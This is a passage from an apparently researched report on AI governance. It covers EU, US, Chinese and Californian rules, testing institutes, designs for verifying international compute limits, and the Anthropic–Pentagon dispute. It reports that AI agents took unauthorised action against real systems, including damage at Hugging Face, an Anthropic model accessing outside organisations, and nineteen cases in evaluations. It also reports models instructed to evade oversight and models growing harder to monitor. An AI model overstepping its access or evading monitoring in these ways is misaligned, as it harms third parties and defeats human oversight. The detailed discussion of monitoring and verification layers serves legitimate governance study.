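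Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) recounts that manipulated sexual images made with the chatbot Grok spread on X in January 2026, and that the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which is separate from the AI Act. The EU was already amending the AI Act, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, so legislators could add a ban on "nudifier" apps to that bill. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish member who led the European Parliament's work on the bill. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also list children's safety among the subjects on which they report agreement, but the Grok scandal, the pending bill and McNamara's push are enough to explain the ban.

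### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. It has 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but only the European Union had ratified it by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention is not yet in force because it needs four more ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member state.

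Ratification would not create many red lines, because under the convention each party is to assess for itself whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban. States can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". The EU, the first party to ratify, said it would meet its obligations concerning companies through the AI Act, which it had adopted before it signed, so for the EU the treaty mostly confirmed existing law.

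### Who has to register a model

Four governments have made AI developers file information about their systems. Only the European and American rules use a training compute threshold to determine which models they cover.

| Rule | Who files | What they file, and when | Penalty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that they will | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Compliance talks, then formal information requests from August 2026 |
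| US executive order, 2023 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Training plans, security measures and test results, to the Commerce Department | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful breach | Some reports in 2024; revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Serious incidents within 15 days; from the larger companies, risk summaries every three months | Up to $1 million per violation for the larger companies | No penalty publicly known |
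| China's 2023 measures | Providers of public AI services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing, in practice before launch | Warnings, fines or suspension | Regulators have ordered unfiled services offline |

The European duty begins before a model is finished, once the developer knows the model will be among the most advanced, according to the European Commission's help page for the Act. Developers whose models pass the threshold must also assess and reduce serious risks. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model doesn't pose such risks despite its size.

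The American rule lasted less than fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. By January 2024, according to the White House, the Commerce Department was using that law to make developers report their safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the regulation was finished. The order could be issued and revoked quickly because Congress did not have to vote on it.

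California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. Companies must publish a report when they release a frontier model, and larger companies must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries address part of the problem with OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, where an unreleased model caused the damage. The law doesn't require developers to register training runs in advance, and the state can't refuse permission for a model. The legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits before it passed the bill.

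China's system is the oldest of the four and has probably processed the most filings. Its internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. A provider tests its service with thousands of questions, many of them about politically sensitive content, and submits the results. Local officials have enforced the rule against small companies. In Chongqing, for example, they shut down a service that gave the public access to ChatGPT without filing. The system shows that a government can make registration work at scale, but it was built to control what chatbots say, so a model could pass and still be able to copy itself to another computer.

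The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 can't have caused the Chinese, American or European registration rules, because China's measures and the American order dated from 2023 and EU negotiators had agreed on theirs that December. The 2023 pause letter is a more plausible influence. In March 2023 its signatories asked governments to track highly capable AI systems and "large pools of computational capability". Seven months later, Biden's order required reports on large models and large computing clusters. The match is fairly specific, but researchers had been discussing computing power as a target for regulation for some time, and the White House had just negotiated its own testing commitments with the same companies. No declaration had proposed the figures of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

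### The Code of Practice and the first European requests

The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Its signatories promise to write a safety framework, set levels of risk they will not accept, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They also promise to send the AI Office a report on each model at about the time of release and to report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. They have five days to report a serious security breach, which would include a model copying its own weights out of the company.

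Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that have signed the Code. Microsoft has also signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused in July 2025, complaining that the Code went beyond the Act. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, still has to show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

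Under the Code, signatories should also have independent evaluators examine a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Schwab and colleagues conclude that even the EU does not require third-party testing. Following the Code helps a developer demonstrate compliance, but the Commission may still disagree. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that had not signed it.

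For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, impose fines, and restrict or recall a model. Draft procedural rules would let the Commission act before opening a formal case. It could keep a model off the market "on grounds of urgency due to a risk of serious damage" to health or safety, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. No other public body that tests frontier models in Europe has comparable power.

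The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents AI developers in their dealings with the EU, describes the earlier approach as very cooperative. Companies with the most advanced models received extra questions. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

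A harder case involved two incidents that summer, the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. By late November the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. None of these accounts mentions a fine or a restriction on a model.

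Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. But the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real. The Commission can also argue that a developer's duty to manage serious risks covers a model's whole life.

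The answer matters for capability red lines because they are meant to catch dangerous abilities before release. If the companies' lawyers are right, the EU could punish a developer for selling a model that breaks into other people's computers, but would have little authority over the same model while it was still in the laboratory.

### What a testing institute can see, and whether it can stop a release

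Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, promising it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American institute, which is part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

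Such agreements can let testers use a model before the public does, try a version without its usual safeguards, and see confidential details of how the safeguards work. Testers usually work on the developer's timetable and through its systems, so they don't hold a copy of the weights. Schwab and colleagues cite complaints from independent evaluators that access is inconsistent and lasts days instead of weeks.

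The British institute's test of two OpenAI models shows the value and limits of this access. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed attempt. OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the testers could measure what the models were capable of rather than what customers could get them to do. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start, so a real company's network would probably have been harder to break into.

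The institute published this after both models had gone on sale. The result was useful outside confirmation of OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. But the institute has no statutory powers, and it tests the models that companies choose to submit. If it had thought the safeguards too weak, it could only have told OpenAI, the government or the public.

Advice can still change a product. In 2025 the American institute found flaws that could have let an attacker take over a user's session with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. But a developer has good reason to fix a flaw that would embarrass it and is easy to fix. Persuading a developer to delay a launch by three months would be much better evidence of influence, and neither institute is publicly known to have done that.

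Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In July 2026 the British institute disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. An institute that tests dangerous models needs strong containment, so a law giving more outsiders access would also have to set standards for the testers.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

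Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues looked at what twenty such jurisdictions, including Brazil, Kenya, Japan, Britain and the EU, had done by 30 July 2026. Five researchers searched official texts for four things: duties to assess large-scale risks, testing, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents. They applied the same eight-step relevance test to each document, recorded where they found nothing, and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction. They found 101 documents containing 382 relevant provisions, excluding military rules and companies' voluntary pledges.

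Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The share was lowest for testing, where six of 136 provisions were binding and 90 allowed self-assessment. The paper is inconsistent about how many of the six apply to model developers. The abstract lists the EU as the only jurisdiction with a binding testing duty for developers, but the detailed findings also include South Korea's Framework Act. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on its findings.

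The researchers found 127 prohibitions. Ninety addressed a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses were binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. More than half of all prohibitions didn't specify how anyone would detect a breach, and none set a capability threshold at which it would take effect. One prohibition covered helping to make weapons of mass destruction, and none covered offensive hacking.

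Since 2023 the main declarations have concentrated on weapons, hacking and loss of control, while legislators have mostly prohibited manipulation, sexual images and intrusive surveillance, where they could build on existing criminal, online safety or human rights law. This difference is some of the best evidence on whether declarations have shaped national law, and it suggests that their influence has been limited. The documents that do mention loss of control describe it in incompatible ways. An Indian guideline calls for human approval of critical actions, while a New South Wales framework includes questions about limits on self-replication and an emergency off switch.

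One of the five authors, Caio Machado, belongs to The Future Society, which co-organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The researchers also thank several people connected with the campaign. These ties give the team an interest in finding gaps that an international agreement could fill, and they do argue that the gaps make agreement more urgent. But their main conclusion, that national practice largely could not provide the basis for a treaty on red lines, does not favour the campaign.

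The team's method probably affects the numbers more than its affiliation does. The team built its categories partly from the EU's law and then found that the EU covered them best. It also chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so 22% is not a global estimate. Counting provisions gives a vague paragraph in a strategy the same weight as an enforceable ban. Written rules can also have more force than their wording suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

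### Two requests followed into law

Of the declarations' requests, the one for companies to publish safety frameworks has gone furthest into law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers thresholds for severe risks, safeguards and the role of outsiders, as the Seoul pledge did. Legislators explained in the law's findings that such frameworks were an established voluntary practice among major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. This is unusually direct evidence of a voluntary practice becoming a legal duty. Anthropic and the other companies that had frameworks before Seoul deserve part of the credit, but the pledge helped make the practice common enough for a legislature to call it established.

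SB 53 does not turn the Seoul promise to stop into a legal rule. It does penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so a company whose framework requires it to halt could be fined for continuing. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore lawfully withdraw its promise to pause. The law may even encourage vague frameworks, because a company can't easily violate one that only obliges it to "consider" a pause.

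The scientists' request about the burden of proof made less progress. IDAIS wanted developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross red lines, and later wanted them to convince a national authority of this. The Code of Practice moves in that direction by requiring signatories to justify to the AI Office their judgement that a model's risks are acceptable. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Beijing statement, chaired one of the expert groups that drafted the Code.

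EU negotiators had settled the Act's own duties on risk before the Beijing meeting, so the meeting did not shape them. Those duties don't require a developer to obtain approval. Under the Code, the developer makes the first judgement and can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree. The office then has to find a problem and act on it. Uuk reports that in November 2026 The Future Society and other campaigners complained to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations still rested on companies' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

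### The American bills

Some members of the US Congress want to reverse that burden. As of 4 December 2026, none of the three major proposals to regulate frontier AI was law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate models and could block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which is close to what the scientists had asked for. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

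None of these bills would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 could stay in force beside a federal system. Any that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The new Congress will have Democratic majorities in both houses, which improves the bills' chances, but President Trump could still veto them.

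## Designs for international audits, 2023 to 2026

A national regulator can demand documents from a company under its own law, as the EU's AI Office did in August 2026, but no government has that power over a laboratory in a rival country. If the United States and China agreed to limit their most capable models, each would have to check on the other's companies without that power and, normally, without access to their buildings. Researchers have been designing such checks since 2023, but much of the equipment they describe doesn't exist yet.

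Governments' willingness to ban something depends partly on whether they can check compliance. An article in War on the Rocks draws this lesson from 1963, when negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives a successful example from late in the Cold War, when better ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control and helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

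### What an auditor would have to establish

Suppose governments agreed that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ operations, no model may be able to copy itself without human help, and nobody may use AI for mass surveillance.

To check the limit on training, an auditor must locate the large collections of AI chips and find out what they have been computing. Both tasks are difficult, but chips are physical objects that only a few companies make, and a big data centre and its power supply are hard to hide. The result is also a number, which leaves the two sides less to argue about.

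The ban on self-replication requires the auditor to examine the model itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three difficulties. The auditor must be sure of having the right model and not a weaker one prepared for the audit. The test must not leak either side's secrets. The test must also detect the ability to self-replicate if the model has it, which may be the hardest part because the science of evaluation is still young. OpenAI's own evaluations could miss what GPT-6 Astra was able to do when researchers told it to evade oversight, and an auditor from another country would presumably know the model less well.

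A ban on surveillance would be even harder to check. The same chips, and often the same model, can both translate documents and search for faces, so the auditor would need to see what police forces and intelligence agencies asked the system to do. Harack and colleagues are similarly pessimistic about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons. In 2025 they rated the prospects "very limited" at the time and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They thought the same effort would let states verify rules on data-centre computing, which states could not yet do.

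The rule on training compute is the easiest to check but the least directly related to the harm. An auditor could confirm that a model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train without learning anything about whether it can copy itself.

### Who would do the checking

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. The following month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he favoured the idea.

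*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a possible design with three parts. Countries would regulate their own developers, for example by approving large training runs in advance and collecting reports from data centres. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. A separate agreement on secure chips, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would build on existing export controls.

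Other drafts would give an agency more power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from nuclear and chemical treaties and would impose a moratorium on dangerous AI development. *Article IV*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let international monitors demand copies of a model during a declared training run. If they saw worrying abilities, they could order a pause until they judged it safe to continue. Developers would be giving these monitors their most valuable property, which may be why the draft also requires robust security and forbids sharing information about lawful runs.

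Inspectors depend on the cooperation of the government they inspect. An analyst in Lawfare argues that any "IAEA for AI" must take into account the trouble that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates have had with Iran, Syria and Russia. In June 2022, for instance, Iran removed IAEA surveillance cameras from its nuclear sites. The agency could report this but could not put them back. The criticism is less about the inspectors' tools than about states refusing to let inspectors use them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the tools themselves, comparing each one with what AI would need.

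*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes relying on a network of AI safety institutes. The institutes would oversee audits of models above a threshold of training compute and could pause their development. Several of these institutes already exist, which would save time, but governments would have to give them a power over developers that the British and American institutes have never had.

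Rival states could also check each other directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. They make verification central because neither government trusts the other. Researchers from both countries have begun working on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to assess what the two governments might realistically verify.

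Two articles published that same month in the online journal Just Security argue for restraint. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) proposes constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier models, in forms that can be verified, reported and independently audited. These constraints would cover more than a cap on training compute, since a developer can do much of the damage after training ends. Auditors would also have to follow decisions inside a company, which counting chips does little to reveal.

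Whether restraint is rational for a government depends on what it fears most. A government that fears an uncontrollable system more than coming second will want to hold back if its rival does too. Its main problem is finding out whether the rival has held back, which good verification would solve. A government that expects to win the race safely doesn't have this reason for restraint, and an audit wouldn't change that.

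*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear historical example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute, and warns that some verification problems may have no technical solution. It favours an international monopoly on advanced AI instead, which could make monitoring less invasive but would require countries to give up some sovereignty. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported a milder version of this idea, a shared research laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

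International inspectors could also certify national regulators, which would oversee the companies themselves. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 asked for this, with access to global markets as the reward. Civil aviation already has a similar system, in which a UN agency audits governments' oversight of their airlines, and the United States restricts airlines from countries whose oversight it judges inadequate. The arrangement would spare companies from foreign inspectors. But a regulator with excellent procedures may still be lenient with a national champion, and the countries with the most advanced models have such large home markets that losing access to foreign ones might not deter them. Military AI would largely escape oversight, since armies don't need export markets.

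### Six layers of verification

An audit design must settle how inspectors would check compliance as well as who they would be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides the checking into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that a government's declarations are true, meaning that its models came from the training it described and its test results are genuine. They also have to confirm that the declarations are complete, meaning that no known data centre did undeclared work and no hidden one exists.

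One proposal, which drew on 18 expert interviews, has six largely independent layers of checks, so that the system could still work if one layer failed. The checks would apply only to projects that run thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out most universities and small companies.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness in 2025 | What it needs | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
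| Security features in chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Basic versions common, but not secure enough against states | Secure chips, perhaps replacing existing ones | Potentially everything the chip processes |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | Devices and analysis unfinished | Devices that both sides have vetted | Parts of models, code and data |
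| Sensors, with partial re-running of work | Computing that the declared work can't account for | Technical problems unsolved | Power meters, and a separate computing cluster that both sides trust | Little from the meters, but code and data from the re-runs |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Nearly ready | Safe channels and protection from reprisals | Whatever an employee passes on |
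| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts of what a company did | Nearly ready | Access to employees | Unwritten technical knowledge |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Already established | Intelligence agencies, but no permission | Whatever the agencies obtain |

The chip features are less mature than they sound. Many AI chips can already block unapproved software and shield data during processing, which protects the owner from hackers. For an international agreement, the chips must also be secure against the owner, who can take them apart and may have a government's help. Both sides must also trust the chips, and the Chinese government has no obvious reason to trust an American chip's record of what happened in an American data centre.

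Devices outside the chip could avoid some of this, because engineers could add some versions to hardware already in use. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its activity, in a case that might destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years.

They also suggest limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside data, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run, which requires constant data exchange. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't need to see any code. That makes it one of the more attractive ideas, at least for data centres that only need to serve customers.

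Re-running part of the declared work gives much better evidence than a power reading, because two different jobs can use similar amounts of electricity. But someone has to provide a computer that both governments believe is secure. Harack and colleagues also rely on a shared data centre for this, along with special verification hardware in ordinary data centres. A government that doubts its rival's chips may well doubt the security of the shared data centre too.

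Verification layers that rely on people need the least new technology. A large training run involves many engineers, any of whom might report a violation. How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, which nobody can measure in advance. Intelligence agencies can work without permission, but a government that discovers cheating this way may be unable to prove it publicly without exposing a source.

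Inspectors could begin with simpler methods while engineers develop the rest. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that such access can often substitute for missing technology. But it would be very intrusive. Harack and colleagues see the conflict between openness and security as the central political problem for some agreements, since opening its data centres may make a state feel less safe.

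Verification devices that monitor a rival's chips could also be used to steal information from them, and those that can switch the chips off could be used as weapons. Baker and colleagues therefore want several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### How visible is a large training run?

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's 2022 H100. A hundred thousand such chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An H100 can draw 700 watts, or perhaps 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers, networking and cooling.

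| Chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 14 megawatts |
| 5,000 | 579 days | 7 megawatts |

On average, 140 megawatts would supply more than 100,000 American homes. A site that size needs heavy electrical equipment and extensive cooling, both of which are visible in satellite images. A 14-megawatt site stands out much less, because many ordinary commercial data centres are as large. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, which lowers all these figures.

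A satellite also can't show what the chips are doing, since a data centre that serves millions of customers may look just like one that trains a model. Inspectors would have to account for how the chips were used. The run in this example uses about 2.9 million chip-days, and an owner of 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year. Confirming 90% of that work would not rule out a forbidden run, because the remaining 10% is enough for one. Inspectors would need to confirm just over 92%, or more than 99% if the owner had a million chips.

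Developers can also train a model across several sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor relatively small data centres, such as those with 5,000 chips. This is partly why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings.

More efficient training weakens the limit even if nobody cheats. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, developers could match a model that first took 10²⁶ operations with 1.25 × 10²⁵, and 10,000 chips could finish training in 36 days instead of 289. That run would be legal under a limit of 10²⁶. Governments could lower the limit as methods improved, but each reduction would apply it to more data centres, owners and harmless work.

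Training after the main run is another difficulty. A developer could improve an existing model with another 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days, using 1,000 chips and less than 1.5 megawatts. The extra training is only 1% of the original run, but it might add an ability that the agreement was supposed to prevent. A rule could count all the training a model has ever had, but inspectors would then need to know each model's history, which is much harder when its weights are freely available. A compute limit is therefore most useful for slowing the largest projects, and it can't replace tests of what models do.

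### Reviews of a company's own promises

An outsider can check, without any treaty, whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this. The reviewer could be one of the big accounting firms, a law firm, a testing organisation such as METR or Apollo Research, or a combination. Accountants know how to check a company's records against a procedure but may not recognise a poor test for self-replication. METR would, but it helped Anthropic with its first framework, so it might end up judging its own advice.

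In the most modest version of the proposed audit, an accounting firm reads documents on how the company intends to govern itself. The company announces that a review took place and does not delay any launch for the result. In the fullest version, accountants and technical experts also interview staff and examine internal reports, monitoring systems and code every year. The public sees a summary, selected outsiders such as regulators can see detailed results, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in the most important areas.

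A reviewer's level of access would have mattered in the dispute over whether OpenAI kept to its framework with Astra. A reviewer who could read the internal test results and interview the people who wrote them might have established when staff concluded that the model was Critical, which couldn't have been done from published documents alone.

Full access takes up managers' time, and a careless reviewer could leak the design of a security system or, at worst, a model's weights. Homewood and colleagues suggest limiting what each reviewer can open, recording what they read, and using secure reading rooms, all of which other sensitive industries do. Employees may also keep quiet in front of an outsider. But research on audits suggests that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit, and they sometimes tell an auditor what they haven't told their managers.

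A compliance review can't make up for a promise that is vague or that the company has already withdrawn. Homewood and colleagues treat assessing whether a framework is good enough as a separate kind of review, and it is probably more important for public safety.

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission compliance reviews. There is no well-documented case of a completed review with published findings, though one may have taken place privately, since a promise to commission a review doesn't require publishing it. METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models comes close, but METR assessed the company's argument about risk rather than its compliance with the whole framework. Audits of information security are more established. Anthropic, for example, holds outside certification under ISO 27001, an international security standard, though this doesn't cover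 whether its models are safe.

### What has been tried

Companies and institutes have tried some parts of these designs. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the British institute on a small trial that used an old public model as a stand-in. They tested it inside a protected part of a chip, where neither the model's owner nor the tester sees the other's secrets. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that helps customers confirm where their chips are, partly by timing the chips' communication with Nvidia's servers. This resembles the location checks in Scher and Thiergart's report, but customers choose whether to install the software, and a government hiding a data centre would not install it.

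The British and American institutes have also tested models together, as allies and with the developers' consent. No international agency inspects AI data centres, and the United States and China have no known arrangement for inspecting each other's. No organisation certifies national AI regulators in the way the Beijing scientists wanted.

The United States and China have discussed an easier measure, which is to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the proposal in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). A warning system could prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but each side would decide what to report, and the other would have no way to check. The same month, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the United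 States did not think global controls were necessary, while China was not opposed to international oversight within the United Nations.

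## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon, 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its model Claude, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. The government then blacklisted the company, which sued in two courts. This dispute provides the most detailed evidence of what happens when a developer defends a red line on use against a government that is also its customer.

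### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic allowed military users to do more than ordinary customers, including offensive hacking, but always kept the two limits. The Pentagon accepted them and granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

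Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. A monitoring tool gave prompts a risk score, but the company had no access to the scores. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that the military respected the limits even while it accepted them.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

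Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is unclear how much of the two limits that draft would have kept.

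### What the limits would have prevented

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that choose and attack targets with no human involved. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to American defence, but he objected that current models were too unreliable. He had offered to help the Pentagon improve them, but it had not accepted.

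Anthropic might lift its limit on weapons once the technology improved, so the limit was not, strictly speaking, a red line. By contrast, the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would apply however reliable the weapons became.

The surveillance limit comes closer, since Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. But he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so the limit gave foreigners abroad little protection. UNESCO's 2021 statement against mass surveillance does not distinguish between domestic and foreign surveillance.

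### Who decides what the military may do

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, objected to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

A military also needs to know that its software will work in a war. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version indefinitely. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers argued models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that they raised special concerns. If testers can't find every unwanted change in a new version, the Pentagon has to trust Anthropic.

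Michael gave two reasons for losing that trust. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic had suggested officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). An army that plans around Claude could reasonably worry that Anthropic would add a third limit during a war.

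Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" protects people less than it appears to. According to the German broadcaster DW, a Pentagon spokesman said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Amodei replied that agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If he is right, the Pentagon could keep its promise to obey the law and still do much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

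On weapons, Anthropic could point to its knowledge of how its own models fail. It also denied seeking a say in individual operations, maintaining that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that operational decisions belonged to the military. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the use the executive had questioned. He had also offered to help it move to another supplier.

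The government has the better case on who should make military decisions in a democracy. If surveillance law is out of date, as Amodei complains, Congress should change it, and a contract is a poor substitute for legislation. The government's argument justifies choosing another supplier, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth also tried to stop every military contractor from buying Claude for unrelated work.

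### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon made separate designations under two laws, and Jones Walker, a law firm, explains that each went to a different court.

| | Military procurement law | Federal supply-chain law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Emergency request | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2-1, 25 September |
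| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |

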